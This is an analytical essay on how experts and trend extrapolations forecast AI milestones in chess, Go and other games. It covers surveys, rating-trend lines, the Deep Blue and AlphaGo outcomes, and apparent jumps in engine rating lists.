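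Some of the disagreement may have come from different readings of the question. Whitley put it to the newsgroup in March 1993, and one reader, Don Wedding, asked whether "defeat" meant a single game or a match. His own answers were 1996 for a game, which was right, and 2020 for a match. Another reader said 1993 for a game and 2003 for a match. Hyatt, who had answered in Edmonton, believed everyone there had meant a match. He thought Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs, which could already be expected to win at least one game out of twenty. With that rating gap, the Elo formula gives the programs an expected score of three to five points from twenty games, so he had good reason to think a single game wasn't worth asking about.

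"Never" is ambiguous too. A third reader gave it as his answer for a match because he doubted that a champion would agree to play a machine after a champion had lost a game to one, so his answer doesn't imply that programs would stay weaker than champions. Kasparov did lose a game in 1996, and he returned for the rematch. Cahlander may have had a similar reason, or he may have thought the programs would stop improving.

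### Hyatt changes his mind

Hyatt was a chess programmer at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. When Whitley asked whether he still stood by his forecast of 2000, he said he now suspected it would be some time between 2010 and 2020. This revision, made four years before the event, changed his forecast from 3 years too late to between 13 and 23 years too late.

His reason was a problem he had been puzzling over for a couple of years, the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can defend. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others, depending on how much effort one side needs to defend it and the other to attack it. This plays out over more moves than a program could search, so the program relied on a general rule that passed pawns are good. In a tournament two weeks earlier, Hyatt's program had a solid position, created one of these pawns, scored its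 position highly, and then got so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. He had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank, where rooks are usually strong, although it had nothing to attack there and was needed elsewhere.

Hyatt described real faults, but he wrongly assumed that programmers had to fix them before a program could beat the champion. He knew that programs were already beating strong players from positions full of weaknesses, because their opponents overreached and fell into tactical traps, but he didn't expect Kasparov to lose that way. He also doubted that Deep Blue would reach its planned search depth of 14 plies, or seven moves by each player.

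Hyatt's new date fits badly with his estimate of the gap. If the best programs were 200 to 300 points behind and needed another 17 to 27 years to catch up, they would be gaining about 7 to 18 points a year. On the Swedish list, the top program later gained almost 50 a year. Hyatt seems to have chosen a date that felt far enough away given what programs couldn't do, without working out the rate of progress it implied.

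The newsgroup's other readers seem to have done no worse than the experts. They predicted dates from early 1994 to 2020 for a program to win a match or play at the champion's level. One of the closest, Paul Hsieh, said 1996 or so but was willing to bet that the winner would not be Deep Thought or Deep Blue. In 1985, Steven Edwards had bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and he won about a year before the deadline. He then went double or nothing on a program reaching the champion's level, either by rating or in a match, by the end of 1995, but Deep Blue didn't win its match until about 16 months after that.

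### Sixteen games, forecast by level

*Which games will survive?* (Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg, 1991), written for a conference in London in August 1990, predicted how well programs would play each of a long list of games in 2000, using a five-step scale. A forecast of the level of play gives more information about the expected speed of progress than a single date does. This forecast is the joint opinion of three people, not a survey, but it covers far more games than any other from the period.

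Tsan-sheng Hsu (not the Hsu who designed Deep Blue) reprints the forecast in the lecture slides *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2024) and explains its scale. "Amateur" is the lowest level. "Grandmaster" means beating most human players, "world champion" means equalling the best human, and "over champion" means being definitely better than the best human. The top level, "solved", means that someone has worked out a strategy that guarantees the best achievable result from the opening position.

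The outcomes below come mainly from those slides, Schaeffer's 2001 review, the University of Alberta's *Solved Games*, and Victor Allis's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, in which he looked back at the forecast after four years.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | Solved | Solution in 1988 | Already true |
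| Qubic (noughts and crosses in three dimensions) | Solved | Solution in 1980 | Already true |
| Nine men's morris | Solved | Solution by 1994 | Right |
| Go-moku (five in a row) | Solved | Solution by 1994 | Right |
| Awari (an African sowing game) | Solved | Above the best humans by 1994; solution in 2002 | One level too high |
| Checkers | Over champion | Above the best humans by 2001 | Right |
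| Othello | Over champion | Program beat the champion 6–0 in 1997 | Right |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Above the best humans by 2001 | Right |
| Backgammon | Over champion | Level with the champion in 2001 | One level too high |
| Renju (go-moku with restrictions on the first player) | Over champion | Solution in 2000 for the basic rules | One level too low |
| Chess | World champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Right |
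| Draughts (10×10 board) | World champion | Close to champion level by 1994 | Right |
| Bridge | Grandmaster | Amateur at best in 1994 | Probably one level too high |
| Chinese chess | Grandmaster | Professional 7 dan by 2007 | Unclear for 2000 |
| Go on a small 9×9 board | Grandmaster | No dated result | Unclear |
| Go on the full board | Amateur | Amateur | Right |

Excluding the two games that were already solved and the two unclear cases, the three authors were right about eight of the remaining twelve games and off by one level on the other four. Allis admits that in 1990 they didn't know qubic had been solved ten years earlier. One correct forecast was also partly their own doing, since Allis himself solved go-moku. The verdict on bridge relies on later judgments. Allis already thought the entry "somewhat optimistic" in 1994, and the forecasters of 2000 again predicted grandmaster level,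 this time for 2010.

Like Hyatt, Allis became less confident about chess as the defeat of the best humans approached. In 1994, three years before it happened, he wrote that it seemed inevitable but that it was unclear whether it would happen within ten years.

The second forecast, from about 2000, also did well where there are dated results. The forecasters expected awari, checkers and Othello to be solved by 2010. Researchers solved awari in 2002, checkers in 2007 and Othello in 2023. The forecasters correctly expected programs to play chess above the world champion's level and full-board Go at amateur level, as the best Go programs were about 1 dan in 2010. They were probably too optimistic in expecting programs to play Chinese chess at world champion level.

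### What the levels say about speed

Together, the two forecasts imply that chess programs would be about as good as the champion in 2000 and definitely better by 2010. Programs did take roughly a decade to move from one level to the other, from the Deep Blue matches to about 2006. This is the closest any group of experts came to forecasting the speed of such a change, and they were about right, although they made the forecast in two steps, the second after Deep Blue had won.

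The Go forecasts end too early to show whether experts anticipated AlphaGo. The second went only as far as 2010, when it expected programs to play at amateur level, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six years later. Van den Herik did predict the pace of progress in an ICGA Journal editorial written after the 2003 computer chess championship. He expected progress in chess, Chinese chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go to be slow and "step by step" until at least 2010, and for longer in Go.

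Go's apparent leap on the five-step scale comes mostly from how the forecasters drew the levels. Programs stayed at "amateur" for decades and then passed three levels at once, but the amateur level covers a very wide range of skill. Allis reports ratings of roughly 8 to 10 kyu for the best programs of the early 1990s, and Tsan-sheng Hsu puts them at 3 dan in 2011. Programs therefore gained ten to twelve grades in about twenty years without changing level. In March 2012 the program Zen beat a 9 dan professional with a handicap of four stones, and four years later AlphaGo beat Lee with no handicap. Programs thus gained the last four stones in about four years, roughly twice the earlier pace. But if programs were really as weak in 1998 as their handicap games against strong players suggested (20 to 25 kyu), they gained well over a grade a year between then and 2011, and the final stretch was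 no faster. Both comparisons rely on Zen's single handicap game, which is weak evidence of its strength.

Specialists could miss a breakthrough even as it happened. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2015), a set of lecture slides whose 2015 edition is dated 22 October, said that Go had seen no major theoretical or practical breakthrough since 2012. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui that same month, but DeepMind did not announce the result until the following January.

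Allis was closer to right about why Go would take so long than about how long it would take. He argued in 1994 that programs were weak at Go because they couldn't learn from experience. A human novice could learn enough patterns in a few hundred games to beat the best program, while a programmer had to write the patterns in by hand. He therefore expected humans to stay ahead at Go for at least ten years, "if not for much longer", and he was correct. The same chapter describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that had learned backgammon by playing 1.5 million games against itself and had lost a match to a former world champion by only 40–39. Allis concluded that a neural network could capture the patterns of backgammon as well as the strongest humans did. He didn't suggest that one might do the same for Go, and even if he had, it would have been hard to predict when.

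### Games in the 2016 survey

A few months after AlphaGo beat Lee, Grace asked researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, 352 of them (21%) replied. For each milestone, they gave the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Eight of the milestones concern games. Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged which milestones AI had reached by February 2023 (Levermore 2023). Grace repeated the questions in 2022, and the last column gives the median answer from that round.

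| Milestone | 10%, 50% and 90% dates (2016) | Reached by February 2023? | 50% date in 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2017, 2019, 2021–22 | Yes | 2027 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2018, 2020, 2022 | No | 2024 |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft | 2018, 2021, 2026 | No | 2025 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2018, 2021, 2026 | No | 2027 |
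| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2019–20, 2024–25, 2035–36 | No | 2032 |
| Beat professionals at all Atari games without game-specific knowledge | 2021, 2026, 2031 | No | 2027 |
| Match a novice at a random computer game after ten minutes | 2021, 2026, 2031 | No | 2032 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2021, 2026, 2031 | Yes | 2031 |

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the experts' forecasts over all 32 milestones, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. He then shifted all their dates to see whether a more cautious or more hopeful panel would have done better. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both), and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts at random among the milestones gave 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which milestones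 would come first.

The method is crude. Grace asked what would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so Levermore allowed an extra year and used the forecast probability for 5.5 years after the survey. He rounded this down to the nearest probability the experts had been given. A task with a 50% date five years away therefore counts as 50% likely, and one with a 50% date six years away counts as 10% likely.

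Levermore's method gives a score of 0.20 for the eight game milestones alone, about the same as for the whole list. But half of that comes from one milestone, a program that explains its moves, which the experts gave a 10% chance and Levermore marked as reached. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of his analysis, defends that verdict by citing a Meta program that negotiated with humans in the board game Diplomacy and a chess game in which ChatGPT explained every move until it began making illegal ones. A stricter judge could easily have marked the milestone as not reached, which would improve the score for games to 0.10 and the score for all 32 milestones to 0.19.

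Levermore and the blog Planned Obsolescence both conclude that progress in game playing was slower than the experts had expected. This is probably true, but the evidence is limited. For three of the milestones judged unmet, the date by which experts gave a 50% chance of success was after 2023, so they were not yet late. The conclusion therefore depends on Angry Birds, StarCraft and the 20-minute Atari test. By Levermore's rounded probabilities, the experts expected AI to reach between two and three of the seven game-playing milestones, and it reached one. If those probabilities were exactly right and the outcomes independent, the chance of AI reaching one or fewer would be about one in eight. It falls to about one in twenty-five if the probabilities are interpolated between the given dates and not rounded. The clearest miss is Angry Birds, the only one of the 32 milestones that Alexander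 found outside the experts' 90% range.

One likely reason games lagged is that nobody attempts some feasible tasks. Beating the champion of Angry Birds would not bring a company the worldwide attention that came from beating the champions of chess and Go. Levermore could only count what laboratories had publicly done, so lack of interest looks the same as lack of ability in his scores.

Some of the milestones were also harder because they limited how much a program could practise. AlphaGo had shown that a machine could beat the best humans at Go with unlimited practice. Grace's Go question limited the program to about 50,000 games, roughly what a top professional plays, and two of the other milestones allowed only ten or twenty minutes of practice. These limits test how quickly a program learns, which Allis had earlier complained about in Go programs. Researchers who had just watched AlphaGo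 win may have thought these milestones were only a small step further.

Another reason, the 2022 answers suggest, may be that respondents choose a wait that sounds about right rather than a date. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the 50% dates for the eight game milestones moved later by a median of five and a half years, compared with three years for the whole list, so the expected wait for games barely changed. The 2022 experts put poker five years away, although the program Pluribus had beaten top players, including a World Series champion, in 2019.

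### Who answered

None of these groups was a random sample of experts. The people in Edmonton had travelled to a computer chess championship and had just seen a program win every game, so anyone who thought the subject hopeless was unlikely to be there. Even a random sample of 43 would leave the median uncertain. With the answers in date order, the usual 95% range for the median runs from about the 15th to the 29th, which could easily cover several years when the answers are so spread out. The 1990 forecast was a single view that three people reached through discussion, so its sixteen entries aren't sixteen independent tests.

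The 2016 survey was much larger, but about 1,300 of the researchers Grace approached did not reply, and they may have thought differently from those who did. Many of those who replied were not specialists in games. Alexander points out that people who work on image recognition or robot arms may never have considered such questions, and that small changes of wording have large effects on people without a settled opinion. Grace also asked some questions in reverse, giving a year and asking for a probability. Levermore compared the two versions for ten milestones. For five of them, including the random computer game and the program that explains its moves, people gave later forecasts when Grace named the year. For the Atari question, the forecasts from the two versions agreed.

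A larger sample would not fix this. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found that predictions of AI in general most often lie 15 to 25 years ahead, for experts and non-experts alike. The Edmonton mean was 16 years ahead, and Hyatt's second guess was 17 to 27. If many respondents default to a similar interval, asking more of them will make the average steadier but not more accurate.

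## Forecasts made by extending a trend

Rather than guess, a forecaster can use past progress to calculate a date for a program to reach the human champion's level. In a trend extrapolation, the forecaster chooses a measure of strength, fits a line to the best program's strength over the years, and finds the year when the line reaches the champion's level. Chess and Go suit this method because their ratings and ranks put weak programs and champions on the same scale.

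Suppose the best program has a rating of 2,500 and gains 50 points a year, while the champion stands at 2,800. The 300-point gap will close in six years. If P is the program's rating, C the champion's, g the program's yearly gain and h the champion's yearly gain, then

wait in years = (C − P) / (g − h)

The champion's improvement usually has little effect on the forecast. If champions improve by 2 points a year, the wait in this example grows from 6 years to 6¼. The other inputs matter much more, as the following table shows for a program that starts at 2,500.

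| Program's yearly gain | Wait if champion is at 2,750 | Wait if champion is at 2,800 | Wait if champion is at 2,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 8.3 years | 10 years | 13.3 years |
| 50 points | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 70 points | 3.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.7 years |

An error in the slope shifts the predicted date by more years when the forecast looks further ahead. If the true gain is 40 points a year and the forecaster assumes 50, a program at 2,500 takes 7½ years to catch up with the champion instead of 6, but a program at 1,300 takes 37½ years instead of 30. An error in the champion's level shifts the date by the same amount however far ahead the forecast looks. At 50 points a year, a 50-point error moves the date by one year.

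The forecaster also has to assume that the line stays straight. If the yearly gain starts at 50 points and shrinks by 10% each year, the program needs almost nine years to make up 300 points. If it shrinks by 20% each year, the program never catches up, because its total gain never exceeds 250 points. After two years, the program would have gained 100 points with a constant yearly gain, 95 with the 10% decline and 90 with the 20% decline, and no rating is accurate enough to distinguish these gains.

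### Straight lines in chess

David Levy's forecast in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986) came from a trend line through chess programs' major results against humans. He told the Computer History Museum that he calculated each program's performance rating in each event, plotted the ratings against the year and drew the best-fitting straight line.

Sources differ on which year the trend line gave. Levy said in 2005, and again in 2016, that it gave 1997. The newsgroup discussion by Phelps and Whitley gives 1994, based on ratings from 1967 to 1985. The 1994 date is probably more reliable, because Whitley was summarising a book that Levy had co-written, and did so four years before 1997 turned out to be correct. Both dates could also be right. Whitley describes 1994 as the year a program might reach the champion's level, while Levy describes 1997 as the year one would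 first win a match, and he may have allowed some time between the two. The signed error is +3 or 0 years, which is good for a forecast made eleven years ahead.

The date of the 1997 match is a better test of Levy's line than the date when programs overtook the best human players, which AI Impacts puts at 2006. The later date would make Levy nine or twelve years too early, but he plotted performances in single events, and a program can perform at the champion's level in one event well before its average strength reaches that level. Levy thought Deep Blue did this in 1997, when it performed at over 2,800 while still slightly weaker than Kasparov.

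In *Computer Chess*, an article written for Dr. Dobb's in about 1993, Coles extended the rating trends of chess programs and top human players to find where they would meet. Programs had gained 40 points a year and top humans about 2, which put the meeting point in 1997 at a rating of about 2,820. Coles gave a tolerance of 10 points, or about three months at those rates.

The date was exactly right, but the forecast was much less certain than that accuracy suggests. Coles's line for programs passes through about 2,660 in 1993, while the article gives the strongest program of the time a rating of just over 2,550. If the line starts from that rating instead and both slopes stay the same, the lines meet in 2000. A forecaster would get the earlier date by assuming that the current program was unusually weak and that programs would return to the trend, or the later date by assuming that the trend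 had already slowed.

Coles warned that computer progress had "no logical inevitability" and that the line might flatten, but he then moved his forecast earlier. IBM's team was planning a machine with 1,000 processors and an expected rating of 3,400, and hoped to play Kasparov in early or mid-1994. Coles concluded that the real date might be 1994. His original forecast of 1997 was correct, so the adjustment made it three years too early.

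The computer scientist Alejandro López-Ortiz also started from a trend and then adjusted it. Judging by the history of computer chess, he expected Deep Thought to be playing at the level of the world's top three by 1998, which was about right. But he allowed for the chance that the developers might lose interest and that humans might improve, and said a computer should beat the champion by 2022. The signed error is −25 years. After the 1997 match, he wrote that he hadn't considered how much harder the teams would try as they got close.

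### Extrapolating from speed

The rating of 3,400 came from Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, the *Scientific American* article by Deep Thought's designers. They extrapolated from the number of positions a machine could examine per second. In the 1970s, programmers had found that each extra ply of search, meaning one more move by either player, added about 200 rating points. With alpha-beta pruning, each ply takes about six times as many positions as the one before. The expected gain from a faster machine is therefore

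gain = 200 × log(speed-up) / log 6

Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, and its planned successor would examine about a billion. The designers counted on at least a 1,000-fold speed-up, which is worth 3.9 more plies of search, or about 770 rating points. Deep Thought had an American rating of 2,552 and had recently been performing at above 2,600, so its successor would play at around 3,400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record rating. They thought it might beat him as soon as 1992. Kasparov replied that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

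In *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, Alliot (1990) passed on an objection from Pierre Nolot, a French commentator. Nolot asked why the designers wrote only that the machine could threaten Kasparov, when a rating of 3,400 should give it about 24 points in a 25-game match against him. Feng-hsiung Hsu answered that the rating came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English version of the article made the designers' reservations clear.

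The designers were wrong about both the schedule and the value of speed. Deep Blue first played Kasparov in 1996, and the 1997 machine examined about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. Even at that speed, the formula puts it about 620 points above Deep Thought, with a rating of around 3,200, or 300 points above Kasparov on the designers' scale. Deep Blue won the 1997 match 3½–2½, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. Coles had suggested that above master level, an extra ply was worth only about 100 points. That figure puts Deep Blue roughly level with Kasparov, which fits the result much better, though six games are too few to be sure.

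The same arithmetic can also show that a forecast is too optimistic. Some members of the 1993 newsgroup hoped that a home computer with the new Pentium chip would beat the champion. Richard Title calculated that the chip was about four times as fast as its predecessor, which would let a program search less than one ply deeper. He concluded that a program rated 2,400 would reach 2,600 at best, which was "still not in Kasparov's league".

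After Deep Blue's victory, Levy (1997) compared experts' guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions examined per second and one from rating gained per year. The two methods give the same forecast if computers double in speed at regular intervals and each doubling adds the same number of rating points. They give different forecasts if someone builds a machine much faster than that schedule predicts, or if each doubling starts to add fewer points. Levy used both results to consider whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov, and concluded that it belonged in the world's top four, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

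### Go: one dan a year

In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and projected that programs would reach superhuman play in four years, in 2015. The signed error is +1. Miles Brundage cited the forecast in the Future of Life Institute article on AlphaGo, published the day before the match against Lee Sedol began.

Public figures for the program Zen give a similar date. The mailing-list post *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* lists Zen's rank on KGS, a server where people and programs play Go, as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. One possible target is 9 dan, the amateur equivalent of the top professional rank. The best-fitting line through all four points rises by 1.3 dan a year and reaches 9 dan around the start of 2015. A line through only the last three points rises by one dan a year and reaches 9 dan in 2016.

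In 2014, Nick Bostrom used the same rate of one dan a year and forecast that programs would reach the target in about a decade, which was eight years too late. The rate was reasonable, but he overestimated the gap. A decade at that rate implies a gap of ten dan, although Zen had been only about four dan short of the target two years earlier. Treating professional ranks as being as far apart as amateur ones could produce such a large gap.

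Others looked at these figures without extending them. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a player observed that Zen had been 1 dan only about two years earlier, called the bots' progress stunning, and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. If Zen had kept gaining four dan every two years, it would have reached 9 dan two years after the thread. AlphaGo beat Lee four or five years after the thread, so extending the trend would have given a date two or three years too early, while the player's guess was five or six years too late.

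An extrapolation could also be much less accurate than a guess. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn calculated that it would take 32 years for a program to beat any Go professional without a handicap, although ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable" to him. His calculation left out any improvement in the Monte Carlo method itself, which he thought might shorten the estimate by a decade. Monte Carlo tree search came into use in Go around 2006, so 32 years meant about 2038 at the earliest. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional, in 2015.

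### Lines against judgement

| Forecaster and date | What the forecaster extended | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1986 | Ratings in events against humans | 1994 or 1997 | +3 or 0 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Positions examined per second | Perhaps 1992 | +5 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1990 | Growth in computing power | By 1998 | −1 |
| Alejandro López-Ortiz, before 1997 | History of computer chess, plus allowances | By 2022 | −25 |
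| Coles, about 1993 | Ratings of programs and humans | 1997, then adjusted to 1994 | 0, then +3 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011 | Strength of Go programs | 2015 | +1 |
| Nick Bostrom, 2014 | One dan a year | About 2024 | −8 |
| Hearn, about 2006 or later | Monte Carlo method held fixed | 32 years | Not about the champion; over 20 years too late for its own event |

Four of the seven forecasts of when a computer would beat the champion were within three years of the actual date. Forecasts made by judgement alone were rarely as accurate, although the median answer in the 1989 Edmonton survey was also only about three years off.

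These totals combine forecasts made at different times by people with different knowledge, so it is more useful to compare forecasts that differ in fewer ways. Coles and the programmer Robert Hyatt both made forecasts in about 1993. Hyatt listed real faults in how programs judged positions and predicted that the event would happen between 2010 and 2020. Coles said he connected the dots with a ruler, and his lines crossed in 1997.

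Levy compared the two methods without meaning to. Three years after drawing his line, he relied on his judgement instead and answered 2014 in the Edmonton survey. He did the same before the 1997 match, when he didn't believe IBM could improve the machine enough in a year and a quarter. He later said he had been "conditioned" by many years of people predicting faster progress than they got. His scepticism had won him two bets, but by 1997 it was less accurate than the line he had drawn eleven years before.

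Brundage argued from cases like these that the surprise of Go experts was no reason to think that progress had been surprising. He said that research on technological forecasting had already found that models beat intuitive judgement and that quantitative forecasts generally beat qualitative ones, and that even "naive models often beat no models". He also doubted that the experts had agreed with one another. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, when a superhuman Go program would exist, and Bowling answered that it would take five years at most.

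Hearn's forecast is an exception, and it suggests when a model is likely to help. Ratings and ranks reflect everything that makes programs stronger, including better algorithms, more hardware and more programmers, so a forecaster can extend a line through them without knowing which of these matters most. Forecasting from hardware alone leaves out the other factors and requires an estimate of how much strength each increase in speed will add. Hearn's forecast was far too late because he held the algorithm fixed, and Deep Thought's designers were too early partly because they overestimated the value of each ply. Kurzweil's forecast succeeded even though he used computing power.

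### Choosing where the line begins and ends

Eight forecasts are too few to establish much, and nobody knows what share of all extrapolations failed. Extrapolations are also as open to selective quotation as other predictions. Levy cited his repeatedly after 1997, and Brundage mentioned Yamashita's after AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, when the forecast looked good.

The forecaster also chooses which years to include. This choice matters most after a period of slow progress, when it is unclear whether the trend has ended. Brundage acknowledged that Go progress slowed in the years after 2011, judging by the highest rank any program had reached on KGS. He also acknowledged that Yamashita would probably have changed his forecast if he had repeated it in early 2015.

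If progress had slowed, the forecast date would have depended on which years the line was drawn through. Suppose the best program had risen only from 5 dan in 2012 to 6 dan in 2015. A line from 1 dan in 2009 to 6 dan in 2015 rises about 0.8 dan a year and reaches 9 dan in 2018 or 2019. A line through only 2012 and 2015 rises a third of a dan a year and reaches 9 dan in 2024, the date implied by Rémi Coulom's guess in 2014 that it might take ten years. Brundage doubted that an extrapolation would ever have suggested ten years or more, but a forecaster in 2015 who thought the slowdown was permanent could have predicted nine years.

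*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) shows the highest ratings on a server where Go programs play one another. The ratings rise slowly from 2006 to 2012 and then jump in 2016. The server was offline from 2012 to 2015, so anyone updating the trend line in 2014 would have needed another source of ratings for the most recent years.

Progress in computer chess also seemed to stall for a time. mclure (1981), in *John McCarthy and computer chess*, reported that brute force might have "hit a brick wall", citing Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the chess machine Belle. Two years later, according to Hsu and colleagues, Belle became the first machine to pass the American master level of 2200. In both chess and Go, forecasters would have done better to fit a line to the longest record available than to the flat stretch alone. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, shows chess ratings rising steadily from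 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year, close to the 40 that Coles had used. But a line fitted to a long record will forecast too much progress if progress really has stopped, and in 1981 Thompson couldn't have known whether it had.

### When a large team joins

Brundage thought a Go forecaster should have expected some progress above the trend. The trend came from small teams with modest hardware and data, while DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo and gave them far more computing power than any earlier Go program had used. Facebook's competing program had one or two developers. Brundage also reports that game AI researchers at a gathering about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. He argued that AlphaGo may not have been ahead of the trend once effort, data and hardware were taken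 into account.

This is reasonable for Go, but it is easier to say in hindsight. The forecaster has to estimate how much strength a large team will add, and nobody had measured that. The trend also already includes some growth in effort. According to computer-go.info, a few amateurs wrote the early Go programs, followed from about 1990 by growing numbers of full-time programmers and increasingly by teams. The forecaster should shift the line only for an increase beyond that growth, to avoid counting the same effort twice.

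In chess, adjusting the trend for IBM's backing made forecasts worse. Deep Thought's designers and Coles both expected that backing to produce a sudden gain, and both were too early, while extending the trend without adjustment gave the right year. One possible reason is that the chess trend already included programs on hardware far beyond an ordinary programmer's reach, since Cray Blitz ran on a supercomputer and Deep Thought on custom chips. The Go trend included no such hardware, so a large company had more room to jump ahead of it.

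A single date is also misleading when it is uncertain whether a large team will enter. Suppose that in 2014 Go programs were four dan below the champion and gaining half a dan a year, so that the trend reached the champion's level in 2022. If a large team entered and added three dan almost at once, programs would reach that level in 2016. A forecaster who gave the team a 50% chance of entering could average the two dates and answer 2019, although programs would not draw level that year in either case. Giving both dates and the probability of each would be more accurate.

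## What the rating records show about jumps

A sudden jump in the programs' strength would partly excuse forecasters who got the date wrong. Rating records can be used to check for one, because they show how strong the best programs were in the years before each match. They show almost no jump in chess but a clear one in Go. Estimates of the Go jump range from about one year of normal progress to more than ten, mostly because people disagree about what normal progress was.

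### Chess ratings rise in a nearly straight line

The Swedish association's list is the best long record for chess. Its ratings draw on thousands of games at tournament speed, so one lucky event can't change them much. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the top rating on the list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. Grace found about the same rate over four decades when she added older estimates from other sources.

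AI Impacts looked for jumps in the list from 1984 to 2018 and found none equal to ten or more years of progress. It considered only one jump notable, which came in 2008 and equaled four years of progress.

People disagree about what a straight line in Elo means. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), part of a series of blog posts, used the line to argue that exponential growth in computer speed sometimes produces less than exponential growth in performance. Some readers replied that a steady gain in Elo is itself an exponential improvement in quality. The Elo formula gives them some support, since it can be rearranged as

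E / (1 − E) = 10^(D/400)

Against an opponent of fixed strength, a program that gains 50 rating points multiplies its ratio of points won to points lost by about 1.33. A program that gains 50 rating points a year for eight years multiplies that ratio by ten.

The disagreement doesn't affect how jumps are measured, because a jump equals the same number of years of progress in either unit, provided the analyst uses a straight line for Elo and an exponential curve for the ratio. For example, a gain of 250 points is five years of progress at 50 points a year. The same gain multiplies the ratio by 4.2, which also takes five years if the ratio grows by a factor of 1.33 each year.

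### The jump in 2008

At 50 points a year, a four-year jump within a single year is a gain of roughly 250 to 300 points. The Swedish association began testing on new computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader, Rybka 2.3.1.

Grace roughly separated the effects of hardware and software. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points when the hardware changed. On two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, the hardware stayed the same, but there was still a large jump when the new Rybka arrived, about 120 points smaller than the Swedish one. Subtracting 120 points from the Swedish jump leaves 130 to 180 for the program, or about three years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity due to better software was only about two years.

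Progress then stopped for a while. In 2013, Grace found no clear improvement on any of the lists since the jump, and the top Swedish rating had fallen about as often as it had risen. But by 2019 the top rating was 3529, close to the 3552 it would have reached by gaining exactly 50 points a year from its 2006 level of 2902. The jump and the pause almost cancelled out over those thirteen years. A forecaster would have predicted far too much progress by extending the trend from 2007 to 2008, or none by using only the next five years.

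The Swedish list leaves out special machines such as Deep Blue, so it can't show any jumps they made. If ratings rose 50 points a year until 2006, the best program for ordinary computers would have been at about 2,450 in 1997. Deep Blue performed at over 2,800 that year, which put it at least seven years ahead. But Deep Blue's forerunner, Deep Thought, had an American rating of 2,552 in 1990, so the IBM team's machines gained perhaps 35 to 40 points a year, slightly less than the usual rate. Deep Blue would have looked like a jump to someone who knew only home computers, but it continued the steady progress of the team's earlier machines.

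### Why engine ratings and human ratings don't match exactly

Only the differences between ratings matter, so whoever keeps an engine list has to choose its overall level, and that choice can be arbitrary. For example, the top programs on the CEGT list all lost around 200 points at the start of 2012. The programs of 2011 still existed and played as well as before, so Grace concluded that the list's keepers had probably changed their method.

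Only games between people and programs can link an engine rating list to human ratings. These games became less informative as programs improved, because the results show little about how far behind a grandmaster is once he loses almost every game. Engine lists also differ from one another in hardware and time limits, and human ratings come from games played under still other conditions.

A second problem is that a 100-point lead on the engine scale may be worth less than 100 points on the human scale. A slightly improved version of a program may calculate everything the older version does and a little more, so it may beat that version by a wider margin than their results against humans would suggest.

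Both problems affect the overtaking date more than the size of a jump. If a whole list is too high, the overtaking date shifts, but the error disappears when one program's rating is subtracted from another's. Uniform stretching enlarges the jump and the normal yearly gain by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. A change of method partway through, however, does create a false jump. The 2012 drop on the CEGT list, for example, looks like the loss of four years of progress, although no program had become weaker.

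### Decades to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. The estimate starts with Bernstein's 1957 program, rated about 800, and ends with Rybka in 2006, an average gain of 43 points a year. The starting point is uncertain, because the 800 rating comes from an unsourced graph by Hans Moravec, and another unsourced graph shows a machine already above 1,000 in about 1950. Ending with Deep Blue in 1997 would shorten the period to 40 years.

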